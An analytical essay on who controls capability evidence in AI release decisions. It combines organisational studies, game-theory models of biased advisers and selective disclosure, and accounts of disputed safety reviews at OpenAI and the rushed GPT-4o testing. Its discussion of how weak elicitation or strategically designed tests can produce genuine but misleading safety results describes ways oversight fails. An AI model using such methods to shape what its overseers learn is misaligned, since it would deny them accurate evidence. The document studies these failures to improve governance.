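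Kenny had other sources of influence besides controlling the reports. He ran the department that would have to operate the machine, so his preference carried some weight regardless of the test results. He also had the support of Brewster, who was at another level of the firm. Clark thinks their relationship may itself have been a political alliance, which Pettigrew's theory does not cover because it deals with rivalry between departments. If the directors trusted Kenny, they might have followed his advice even after reading all the technicians' reports.

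The directors' trust in Kenny is hard to separate from his control of information. They had to rely on his reputation partly because they couldn't judge his evidence, and his control of that evidence protected his reputation. A manager finds it harder to stay trusted when his rivals can tell the board about his mistakes.

Pettigrew also found that the manufacturers differed in how much access they had to the people with power in the firm, and in how well they understood who those people were. A salesman who knew that Kenny mattered could concentrate on him, and one who could reach a director could bypass him. Some of the winning manufacturer's advantage may therefore have come from its own salesmanship, and Kenny may have been a target of that salesmanship as much as he was the manufacturer's sponsor.

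The study is good evidence that Kenny filtered information in his own favour. The filtering quite likely helped him, but the study does not establish that it was decisive. A stronger test would need either a purchase in which the directors received the technicians' reports directly or a record of what the directors preferred before Kenny wrote to them.

It is also unclear how far findings from one firm generalise. The four purchases are not independent cases, since the same company made them all. Students of office politics tend to report the manoeuvres that worked, as Clark notes of two earlier researchers, and a gatekeeper whose reports the board ignored would have been a less interesting subject for a book. The novelty of computers probably mattered a good deal too. A board that has used several computers has seen for itself which promises came true, and a manager cannot filter that experience.

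An AI company's chief executive usually understands the product far better than these directors understood computers, but the knowledge needed to judge a test result may be narrow. For example, judging whether a test shows that a model could guide a beginner through dangerous virology takes some knowledge of virology and of how testers draw out a model's abilities. An executive who lacks either is in nearly the same position as the directors when told that "the model did not reach the threshold", which is a one-line summary like "A is faster".

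### Information gathered for show

Pettigrew's argument assumes that the board used the information Kenny sent. *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol*, by Martha Feldman and James March (1981), gives a reason to doubt this. It reports studies in which organisations gathered more information than they used and still asked for more. They collected some of it after they had more or less made the decision, and complained of having too little while ignoring what they had. These findings did not fit the textbook view that a sensible decision-maker pays for information only when it is relevant and reliable enough to be worth the cost.

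Ordinary incentives are part of the explanation. The people who ask for a report seldom do the work of writing it. After a failure, critics blame a manager for lacking information but hardly ever for collecting more than he needed, so he is safer with too much. Organisations also collect facts to monitor their surroundings, with no particular decision in mind. And much information comes from people who want to influence the decision, so the decision-maker has good reason to discount it.

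The rest of the explanation is that asking for information has symbolic value. In a society that admires reasoned choice, it signals that a person chooses well. In a discussion of the paper, the blog Eight to Late (2012) describes the volume of information as a measure of the decision-maker's competence. Requesting reports can be useful even if nobody reads them, because it reassures colleagues and outsiders that the decision was made properly.

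If the directors of Brian Michaels asked for reports mainly to look careful, Kenny's selection of facts may have changed nothing. The directors would then have used the reports to justify a choice they had made on other grounds, such as price or their trust in him. Pettigrew's counts cannot rule this out, since they measure what the board received, not what it read or believed.

But directors who never open the ten pages may still act on the one-line conclusion, and may even trust that line more because the report is long. The ten pages would then serve mainly as a show of care, as Feldman and March argue, but whoever wrote the line would still have the influence Pettigrew describes. The same could happen with an evaluation team. The company might publish hundreds of pages of test results largely to show that it was careful, while the chief executive based the decision on a single sentence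 about whether the model had crossed a threshold. The length of the published document would then be a poor guide to the team's influence.

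## When control of evidence gives control of a decision: four models

The directors in Pettigrew's study seem to have taken Kenny's reports more or less at face value. A warier board would have read his letters knowing which manufacturer he wanted. Since the early 1980s, economists have used simple mathematical games to work out how much influence an adviser keeps over someone who knows his preferences. In these games, a better-informed adviser makes a report and a decision-maker responds to it. The economist looks for an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own.

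Four of these games are relevant to release decisions, with an evaluator as the adviser and an executive as the decision-maker. In one, the evaluator can only talk about his evidence. In another he can hide it, in another he can choose which evidence to collect, and in another he can put more work into finding it than the executive does.

### Advice that nobody can check

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models an adviser who has private information and can say anything he likes about it. In an AI version of their game, the evaluator has tested a model and knows *t*, the amount of restriction that its dangers warrant, on a scale from 0 (open release) to 1 (no release). The executive knows only that every value of *t* is equally likely. She reads his report and imposes a restriction *y*. She wants *y* to equal *t*, and her loss is (*y* − *t*)². He always wants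 somewhat more restriction than she does, so his loss is (*y* − *t* − *b*)², where *b* is his bias. She knows *b* but cannot check his report, which affects his loss only through her choice of *y*.

Complete honesty is not an equilibrium. Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the executive believes whatever she reads. An evaluator who finds that 0.4 is warranted will report 0.5, because that gets him the restriction he wants. She can foresee this, so she stops believing him. There is always an equilibrium, which economists call *babbling*, in which she ignores the report and he, knowing that, writes the same thing every time.

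Between these extremes, vague reports can still convey information. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works through the simplest case, in which the adviser, here the evaluator, says only "low" or "high", with a cut-off at *c*. When the executive hears "low", she knows that *t* lies between 0 and *c* and picks the midpoint, *c*/2. When she hears "high", she picks (1 + *c*)/2. The evaluator will report truthfully only if he is indifferent between the two words when *t* is exactly *c*. His ideal restriction there, *c* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between her two responses, which gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

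With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3. The executive imposes a restriction of 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". An evaluator who finds that 0.3 is warranted wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. If he finds that 0.2 is warranted, he wants 0.3. He then truthfully reports "low", because "high" covers such a wide range of dangers that reporting it would lead to much more restriction than he wants.

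He cannot credibly say much more than this. In an equilibrium with several messages, each interval must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. With a bias of 0.1, three intervals would need lengths of at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to 1.2 on a scale of length 1. A bias of 0.05 allows three messages. At a bias of 0.25 or more, even two intervals do not fit, so the report conveys nothing.

The two-word report still helps the executive, reducing her average squared error from about 0.083 to about 0.031. But the evaluator's bias does not get him more restriction on average. The executive imposes a restriction of 0.15 in 30 per cent of cases and 0.65 in the other 70 per cent, which averages 0.5, the same as if she knew *t* herself. His bias only makes his reports vaguer, which also hurts him. His average loss is about 0.041, but it would be 0.01 if he could prove what he had found. A biased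 evaluator therefore has a selfish reason to want results that others can check.

This changes if the decision is a plain yes or no. Suppose the executive would withhold a model when the danger exceeds 0.5 on the same scale, and the evaluator would withhold it above 0.4. He recommends withholding whenever the danger exceeds 0.4. The danger averages 0.7 when he recommends withholding and 0.2 when he recommends release. Her threshold lies between these averages, so she does better to follow him in both cases. The company then makes the decisions he would have made himself and withholds 60 per cent of its models, whereas she would have withheld 50 per cent if she had known the danger of each. *Accept or Reject*, a paper on yes-or-no decisions, shows more generally that if the decision-maker has no information of her own, informative advice leads to the same outcome as handing the decision to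 the adviser.

Even here, his power is limited. Suppose she would withhold the model only if its danger were above 0.7, and he would withhold it above 0.3. When he recommends withholding, the danger averages 0.65, which is below her threshold, so she releases the model anyway. Real release decisions include both kinds of choice. Executives decide whether to release a model, and a recommendation can come close to deciding the matter. They also decide how strict the safeguards should be, where they can discount what they hear.

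With the sliding scale, an executive might do better to let the evaluator decide. He would choose *t* + *b*, so with a bias of 0.1 her loss would be 0.01, about a third of what she loses by listening to him and deciding herself. Even at a bias of 0.25, when she can learn nothing from his report, she would lose less by delegating (0.0625) than by deciding without information (0.083). Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that delegation beats advice unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes her worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

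Later work weakens the case for delegation. An executive could limit the precision of the evaluator's information, for instance through his budget, and *Informational control and organizational design* finds that Dessein's result then reverses when the two want nearly the same thing. In Deimen and Szalay's (2017) model, the expert chooses what to learn. In some cases he studies what is equally useful to both, because the decision-maker would discount anything else, and advice then does better than delegation. But Deimen (2023) found, for two divisions of an organisation, that better information can be a reason to delegate a decision even to people with less at stake in it.

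Crawford and Sobel's game leaves out the checks that evaluators face in AI testing. Colleagues can rerun an automated test or read the transcripts, and an evaluator who invents a score risks his job. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) allows for this by penalizing the sender more the further a report is from the truth. Crawford and Sobel also assume that the executive knows the evaluator's bias, but a chief executive may not know whether her head of biology testing is unusually cautious or keen to ship. Their game fits best when she asks how worried she should be about something the scores don't settle, because nobody can check the answer.

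### Evidence that an evaluator can hide but not fake

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately in 1981, studied the opposite case, in which the adviser has proof of what he knows. He can withhold this proof but cannot forge it.

Suppose a test gives a danger score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and the executive restricts a model more tightly the higher she thinks the score is. An evaluator who favours restriction plans to show her scores above 50 and hide the rest. She understands the plan, so when he is silent she assumes a score of 25, the average of those he would hide. But an evaluator with a score of 40 would then get a tighter restriction by showing it. He therefore shows everything above 25, and she lowers her guess to 12.5. The same reasoning repeats until he shows every score above zero. Economists call this *unravelling*.

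The executive should interpret silence according to what the silent person wants. In Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*, buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product. Silence from a product manager who wants to launch likewise suggests danger. An evaluator who wants restrictions would be glad to report danger, so his silence suggests that the model is safe. An executive who received three alarming results from such an evaluator and knew of nine more could assume that the nine were reassuring, so the evaluator would gain nothing by sending them late.

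Unravelling breaks down when the evaluator might really have nothing to show, as the accounting scholar Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985. Suppose that a quarter of the time the evaluator has no score, because the software failed or the deadline came too soon, and that he cannot prove this. In equilibrium he hides every score below 33. When he reports nothing, he is equally likely to have no score, in which case the danger averages 50, or to be hiding one, in which case it averages about 17. The executive therefore assumes a danger of 33, so he shows her only scores above that. This gets him extra restriction on the safest models, but when he really has no score, she is less cautious than she should be. If he lacked a score only one time in 25, he could hide only scores below 17.

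Evaluators of AI models have plenty of such excuses. Tests crash, launch dates move earlier, and a new model may need methods that nobody has finished building. The more basic problem is that an executive cannot suspect a test is missing if she has never heard of it. A list of tests fixed in advance would make each gap visible. Anthropic stopped fixing its evaluations in advance in 2024, which gave it better tests but made gaps harder to notice.

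The assumption that nobody can fake evidence also holds better for danger than for safety. A transcript of a model producing a working attack on a well-defended network proves that it can, whereas a low score may only show that the testers did not try hard. Someone who wants a launch can therefore obtain genuine low scores, with complete logs, by commissioning a weak test.

### Choosing the test

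*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines what an adviser can achieve by controlling only which evidence is produced. The adviser designs an investigation and must report its result honestly, and the decision-maker knows exactly how the investigation works. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict every defendant. The example's numbers also apply to an evaluator who wants an executive to hold back every model.

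The executive and the evaluator both initially believe that a new model has a 0.3 probability of being dangerous. The executive will hold the model if that probability reaches 0.5 and release it otherwise. With no test, she always releases. With a perfect test, she holds 30 per cent of models. The evaluator can get more holds with a less accurate test that flags every dangerous model and 3/7 of the safe ones. Out of 100 models, it flags 30 dangerous ones and 30 safe ones. A flagged model therefore has a 0.5 probability of being dangerous, so she holds it. She holds 60 per cent of models, although she knows that 70 per cent are safe and that he designed the test to produce holds.

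She responds rationally to each result. After a flag, holding is at least as good for her as releasing, and after a clean result she knows the model is safe. Averaged over both results, her belief that the model is unsafe is still 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0). The evaluator influences her by distributing the evidence so that a flag raises that belief only as far as needed to make her hold. With the test, she makes the right decision for 70 models in 100, no more than if she had released everything untested.

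A product manager can influence a cautious board in the same way. Suppose the board will release a model only if the probability that it is dangerous is 0.5 or lower, and the initial probability is 0.6. Without a test, the board would hold every model. The manager designs a test that clears all the safe models and 2/3 of the dangerous ones. Out of 100 models, the test clears 80, half of which are dangerous, so the board releases all 80.

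| Outcome for 100 AI models | Evaluator's test (30 dangerous) | Product manager's test (60 dangerous) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and held | 30 | 20 |
| Safe and held | 30 | 0 |
| Dangerous and released | 0 | 40 |
| Safe and released | 40 | 40 |

Both designs have familiar counterparts in AI testing. The manager's test raises no false alarms but misses most real dangers, as weak elicitation tends to do. The evaluator's test resembles one with a very low indicative threshold, where any sign of ability counts as a warning. Neither design requires anyone to say something false or hide a result.

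Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating would gain the adviser more. If an executive starts at 0.3 and acts at 0.5, control of information alone can therefore get the evaluator a hold in at most 60 per cent of cases. This maximum is the starting probability divided by the probability at which she acts. If she would hold a model only at 0.9, even the best-designed test would get him a hold in a third of cases. If she already intended to hold the model, he could gain nothing from a test and might prefer not to run one.

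Some biased designers would choose a fully revealing test. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a lobbyist who commissions a study for a politician. He does best with a study that reveals everything if the policy he wants responds more than half as strongly to the facts as the one she wants, and with no study if it responds less than half as strongly. A constant difference between their ideal policies doesn't affect his choice. The evaluator in Crawford and Sobel's game, who always wants 0.1 more restriction than the executive, would therefore choose a fully revealing test if he could commit to one. An evaluator who wants the same restriction whatever the tests find is more worrying, because he would do best with no test.

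The arithmetic is too precise for real AI tests. To flag exactly 3/7 of safe models, an evaluator would need a set of models already known to be safe or dangerous, and nobody has one. The executive would also have to know the test's error rates and start from the same beliefs about the danger as the evaluator. Robertson shows that the prosecutor's advantage also depends on knowing precisely how much the judge wants to avoid convicting an innocent person. If the executive needed a probability of 0.6 before holding a model, and the evaluator didn't know this, the test in the example would produce no holds, while a perfect test would have produced 30. An evaluator who knew the executive's threshold could design a test that produced 50.

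Extra information disrupts the design even more easily. A flag leaves the executive exactly undecided, so one reassuring result from another source could persuade her to release. The adviser must also be unable to change the investigation once he has begun. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite clinical trials, whose investigators register the design before they enrol anyone. OpenAI partly makes this kind of commitment by setting indicative thresholds beforehand. But if evaluators keep improving their prompts and tools after seeing the first scores, they have not committed to a fixed test, and the executive can't easily tell what a high score means.

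The expense of testing is a smaller problem, because Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) extended the method to tests that cost more when they remove more uncertainty. The broader lesson also holds when the results are less precise. A sceptical reader who knows what a summary leaves out can correct for its slant, but she cannot recover information that a test never produced.

### Formal and real authority

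In these three games the evaluator starts with better information or can choose any test, and the executive cannot investigate for herself. Aghion and Tirole (1997) let both of them investigate in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, which is the source of the distinction between formal and real authority. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but she will refrain if he is much better informed and his aims are not too far from hers.

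In an AI version, an executive and an evaluator are looking for a good release plan, which sets the safeguards and the customers. Several plans look alike at first, and at least one would be a disaster. The executive has probability *E* of learning what each plan would lead to, and the evaluator independently has probability *e*. If the executive knows, she imposes her favourite plan, whatever the evaluator recommends. If only the evaluator knows, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, since picking a plan blindly would be worse. If neither knows, they do nothing.

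His advice decides the matter with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, where *E* is the probability that she is informed and *e* the probability that he is. If *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.8, his advice decides 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent of cases. She decides on her own knowledge in 20 per cent, and in the remaining 16 per cent neither of them knows enough to act. If she raises *E* to 0.6, the share his advice decides halves to 32 per cent, although her formal authority has not changed.

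The evaluator's influence falls further once he adjusts his effort. Finding out takes effort, which benefits him only when she does not already know. He works until the burden of a little more effort equals (1 − *E*) times the benefit he gets from his favourite plan. If that burden rises in proportion to *e*, and is scaled so that he reaches 0.8 when she is at 0.2, then he drops to 0.4 when she rises to 0.6, and his advice decides just 16 per cent of cases. The probability that at least one of them knows what to do also falls, from 84 to 76 per cent.

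Whether the executive gains by studying harder depends on what Aghion and Tirole call *congruence*, the share of her best possible gain that she can expect from the evaluator's favourite plan. At a congruence of 0.5, studying harder raises her expected gain from 52 to 68 per cent of the best possible. At 0.9 it lowers her expected gain from about 78 to 74 per cent, even before counting the time she spends. An executive who agrees with her evaluators on most things may therefore do better to leave the studying to them. Aghion and Tirole even argue that a superior benefits from having too many subordinates, because they can believe that an overloaded superior won't interfere.

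If congruence were zero or negative, the executive would have no reason to approve a plan she did not understand, and the evaluator's knowledge would give him no authority. Common ground also matters in Crawford and Sobel's game. When interests are completely opposed, no equilibrium is better than babbling, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*. Chakraborty and Harbaugh state that, in general, uncheckable advice on a single question can be credible only if the expert's incentive to exaggerate is not too large. An evaluation team that the chief executive regards as opposed to every launch would therefore lose influence over her even if its tests were excellent.

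Congruence also affects what evaluators teach their superiors. Before either investigates, the evaluator may know something that would make his superior's investigation easier, such as how to read a particular kind of test. In Aghion and Tirole's game, he shares it only if he expects her favourite plan to give him a fraction of his own best gain greater than *e*, the probability that he is informed. An evaluator who is informed 80 per cent of the time would help her only if he expected her plan to give him more than 80 per cent of what he could get from his own. Otherwise he is better off if she stays ignorant. The superior chooses whom to appoint, and she might not want the ablest evaluator. *Advice and Competence* (2025) describes a trade-off between getting advice more often and getting more informative advice, which sometimes leads a leader to prefer an adviser of limited competence.

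Aghion and Tirole found that urgency increases a subordinate's real authority, because a superior with little time is more likely to approve the subordinate's proposal. This may work against evaluators at an AI company, because the urgent proposal is usually the launch itself, which comes from the product side. Urgency then gives real authority to the product managers, and evaluation becomes one of the checks there is no time for. The assumption that ignorance leads to inaction is doubtful for the same reason. Once a company has announced a release date, an executive who has learned nothing about the model's dangers will probably release it.

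Two other assumptions fit AI testing poorly. The first is that the executive's chance of being informed is independent of the evaluator's, yet most of what she can learn about an AI model's dangers comes from his tests. The second is that he makes less effort when she takes a close interest. But an evaluator who fears that an AI model could help to kill thousands of people might work harder for a well-informed and sceptical executive, because he would need stronger evidence to convince her.

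Aghion and Tirole also suggest ways to measure real authority. One is to count how often superiors overrule their subordinates, correcting for proposals that subordinates never made because they expected to be overruled. Another is to see whom outsiders try to win over. By that test, Kenny had a good deal of real authority, because he was a natural target for computer salesmen.

### The conditions for control

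An evaluation team's control of capability information should give it substantial control over a release when four things are true:

- The executive has few rival sources. A second evaluation team or a group of outside assessors can supply the extra result that changes her mind. So can A/B tests, in which a company compares versions of a product on live users, though these measure popularity better than danger.
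- She finds the results hard to check, and in particular cannot tell when one is missing. If she knows which tests the team ran, she can demand the results or assume the worst about the team's case.
- The evaluators control the design of the tests, including how hard they try to draw out a model's abilities. An executive who sets the budget and the deadline has taken part of this control away from them.
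- The evaluators and the executive share some of their aims, so that she prefers following their advice to ignoring it.

Shared aims matter less when everyone can see how a test works and what it found. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and the judge still acts on his evidence. When the executive has to take the evaluators' word for a danger, she will act on it only if their aims are close to hers. But if their aims are very close to hers, they have little reason to steer her decision, since she would mostly choose what they want if they told her what they found.

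## What OpenAI's board was told about safety reviews, 2022–2023

In all four models, an evaluator reports to an executive. An executive also reports to a board, and can control what the directors learn in much the same way. OpenAI's directors believed that their chief executive, Sam Altman, had done this. They dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and he returned five days later. Several directors and executives have since described occasions when they believe he misinformed colleagues about safety reviews.

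The board ran the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business. Three of its six members worked at the company: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora. These independent directors saw little of the company's daily work. McCauley testified that the arrangement depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed, according to Piedmont Exedra. Her testimony was part of a lawsuit against the company by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder. The case went to trial in California in spring 2026, and much of the evidence about the safety reviews comes from it.

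### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, used OpenAI's models in its own products. The two companies reviewed the riskier models through a joint Deployment Safety Board (the "safety board" below, to distinguish it from OpenAI's board of directors). Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) dates the safety board's procedures to 2021. A model that reached a capability threshold the companies had agreed on went to the safety board before its first release or before "downstream deployment", meaning its use in a further product. The review included finding out what the model could do. The models reviewed included GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

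Both companies took part in the reviews, but public accounts contain little information about who sat on the safety board. In a deposition played at the trial, Toner compared building AI models to alchemy and said that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, as Lopatto (2026) reported for The Verge.

Rules of this kind leave room for argument about whether a small trial counts as a release and whether a revised version of an approved model needs its own review. Both questions came up within two years of the safety board's creation.

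### The Bing test in India

In November 2022 Microsoft was testing a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, on members of the public in India. The chatbot was already behaving badly, according to *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, a Windows Central article published in early 2023 after Bing's wider launch had run into the same trouble. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times he had heard inside the company that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, months before the model's release.

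Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it said that some of the tests had used an early version of GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand but had approved them later. A company has little reason to invent such an admission, so this is the best established of the three episodes.

It is less clear how much the missing review mattered. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the model did not pose a huge risk but that skipping the review set a bad precedent, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026).

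The directors complained that nobody had told them about the test. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, gave the fullest account in a 2025 book excerpt. The excerpt drew on dozens of interviews with insiders, according to Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*. Hagey writes that an employee stopped one of the independent directors in a hallway and mentioned the test after a six-hour board meeting in which neither Altman nor Brockman had raised it.

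Altman may have thought a small test by another company was not worth the directors' time. Whatever his motive, the directors could not infer anything from his silence because they did not know about the test.

### Three features and one approval

In the second episode, during the same winter, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one.

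If this account is right, Altman told the directors something false, and one of them could show that by reading the file. Jim Kenny, by contrast, had only selected among true facts when informing his board. Because the statement was so easy to check, Altman may not have meant to deceive anyone. He may have been careless, or have mistaken a review in progress for a finished one. Toner came to see the false statement as part of a pattern. In a May 2024 podcast interview, she said that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, Quartz reported. She also said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter (Hetzner 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

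Altman replied that he disagreed with her recollection. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, pointed out in The Economist that ChatGPT had begun as a research project built on a model already available for more than eight months. This is a fair answer about ChatGPT, since the directors had less reason to expect a warning about an old model in a new form, but it does not address the three approvals.

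### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review

On 6 November 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could handle longer documents. Hagey reported that Altman had told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department thought the model did not need to go to the safety board. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who said he had given no such advice.

Murati has since repeated the central claim under oath. A lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth when he said that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board, and she answered "no", according to Futurism. Her testimony concerns what Altman said about the lawyers and doesn't establish that the model needed a review or that it went without one. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review. When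 Molo put this to David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert paid by Musk's side, Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer was only assuming that Molo's account was true.

The directors heard about the dispute through Sutskever. The independent directors, probably through D'Angelo, had asked him for screenshots to support his complaints about Altman. He sent the three of them a 52-page memo by a form of disappearing email. One section accused Altman of lying to Murati about the opinion of the lawyer, Jason Kwon. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he expected him to find a way to make the discussions with the directors "disappear".

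In a deposition in October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever about this section. All its screenshots had come from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. He conceded that he had only thought he knew Altman's position on a review. He said none of this had changed his view of Altman, but it had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

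The directors had therefore avoided relying on Altman for information by relying on Murati and Sutskever instead. Murati supplied the evidence for the memo, and Sutskever, who arranged it, testified that he thought the right response was to dismiss Altman. The memo fits the pattern of steering at least as well as anything Altman told the board. But the directors had asked for it and knew that its author was a critic, so they could have discounted it or put the same questions to Kwon themselves.

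### What the WilmerHale review concluded

After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the report itself. According to the summary, the lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman (Fortune, 2024), not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

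Taylor and Summers later said the review "rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern necessitated Mr. Altman's replacement", as quoted in Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*. That is a judgement about what the directors ought to have done, whereas the claim in the summary was about their motives.

Toner agreed about the motive. Within weeks of the dismissal, she told the Wall Street Journal that it was about a lack of trust, not AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). Her later complaints are consistent with this, since a director who finds that a statement about safety approvals is false may conclude that she can't do her job, even if she has no opinion on whether GPT-4 is dangerous. McCauley described the problem similarly at the trial: "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

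The WilmerHale conclusion is therefore evidence against the popular story that the directors saw a frightening test result and tried to stop a launch. It leaves open whether Altman misinformed them about reviews, since the published summary does not discuss the three episodes. The trial did not settle that question either. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), the jury found for OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late. Jurors could accept that argument whatever they thought of Murati or Toner.

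The witnesses have their own interests, too. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, and Murati supplied material for the case against him. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how lawyers for Musk, who owns a competing AI company, used the witnesses' testimony to attack Altman's credibility. The accounts support one another on the general charge, but they are less independent than they look on particular incidents, because Sutskever's evidence about GPT-4 Turbo came from Murati.

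### What a direct reporting line would have changed

The safety board could review a model, but OpenAI's directors had to make the executives respect the result. If the directors learned of a review only from Altman, they could be told that a model had been approved when it had been refused, or never hear of the refusal, and the review would not constrain him. This could happen without any dishonesty on his part, because an executive with a crowded agenda tends to leave out items that make trouble for him.

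The obvious remedy is for the reviewers to send their decisions to the directors and the chief executive at the same time. OpenAI promised something similar in its first Preparedness Framework, a month after Altman's dismissal. This would have worked well for the three GPT-4 features. The directors would already have known about the one approval when Altman spoke, and Altman, knowing that, would probably have checked first. Instead, the correction depended on Toner choosing to ask.

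Sending review decisions to the directors would have helped much less with the test in India, because there was no review before it. Kokotajlo said that the safety board itself learned of the test only afterwards, from reports that Bing was behaving strangely. To notice the missing review, the directors would have needed a list of every trial on outside users to compare with the list of reviews. They also had no authority over Microsoft's staff, and could only have told OpenAI's executives to object.

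The argument over GPT-4 Turbo came at an even earlier stage. It was about whether the safety board had to see the model at all, and reviewers can't report on a model that nobody has submitted. It might have helped to require any exemption to be in writing, in the lawyer's own words, with copies to the safety board and the directors. Altman could not then have passed on Kwon's opinion by word of mouth, accurately or not.

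There is little sign that better information would have changed a release. Campbell did not think the Indian test was very dangerous, and the public accounts of the three episodes do not describe a launch that the directors would have stopped had they known more. The information did matter to the decision whether to keep the chief executive.

The directors had less control than they expected. They used their formal authority to dismiss Altman, but nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless he came back. He returned, and Toner and McCauley left the board. The directors had said very little in public about their reasons, and a file of the safety board's decisions might have helped them explain themselves, but it would not have given them another way to keep the staff.

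The directors could also have learned more without a new reporting line, by using the model themselves. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Nathan Labenz describes testing an early GPT-4 for OpenAI as an outsider and contacting the board before the release. His impression was that the directors had not tried the model and did not know about its jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. This is one tester's impression, but an afternoon with the model would have taught them things that no summary was likely to convey.

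Without that experience, OpenAI's directors would probably have accepted the safety board's conclusions without checking them, as they had once accepted Altman's. Having the safety board report directly to them would then have shifted some influence from Altman to the reviewers, who worked for OpenAI and Microsoft.

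## GPT-4o: a fixed launch date in 2024, testers overruled in 2025

OpenAI had its first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework in spring 2024 with GPT-4o, a model that accepted text, images and sound and could reply in speech. It later became ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI kept revising it. Two decisions about GPT-4o put executives at odds with staff who tested it. In May 2024, executives set the launch date before the evaluators had the finished model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that some testers had said felt wrong.

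### A week of testing before a fixed date

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's developer conference. *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) cites unnamed insiders who said that OpenAI chose the date to draw attention away from Google. OpenAI replied that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

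In July a Washington Post article, reprinted in the Sun Journal, described how the evaluators had worked towards that date. Three people told the Post that some of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry through the tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with bioweapons. The testers squeezed these tests into a single week, despite complaints from employees. Before the testing began, OpenAI had invited staff to a party to celebrate the launch. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Many employees expected GPT-4o to pass, but were dismayed that OpenAI had treated its new procedure as an afterthought.

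The party invitation doesn't prove that the launch date was fixed, because the company could still have cancelled the party. It does suggest that the organisers expected the model to pass its tests.

A representative of the Preparedness team gave the Post a more favourable account. He admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it", but said a week was enough to complete the tests. His team had expected to be short of time. In April he and the company's leaders, including Murati, agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held dry runs, booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey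 Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and had committed to allow more time in future.

The fallback plan gave the evaluators some influence, because an alarming result would have changed which version OpenAI launched, but it would not have changed the date. According to Kahn and colleagues, the safety teams worked more than 20 hours a day and pleaded with Murati for an extension. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, against the wishes of the commercial staff, but this time she said the date could not move. The source for this put the testing window at nine days, so the two accounts may refer to different tests.

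Later lawsuits blame Altman personally. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT about it, allege that Altman brought the deadline forward to compete with Google and so "made proper safety testing impossible", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes the stronger claim that Altman "personally overruled his safety team". Both are one side's allegations, and the second complaint repeats the remarks about the party and the failed process that the Post had already printed. According to the press accounts, Murati turned the evaluators down, but those accounts don't establish whether anyone had told her to.

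### What evaluators cannot learn in a week

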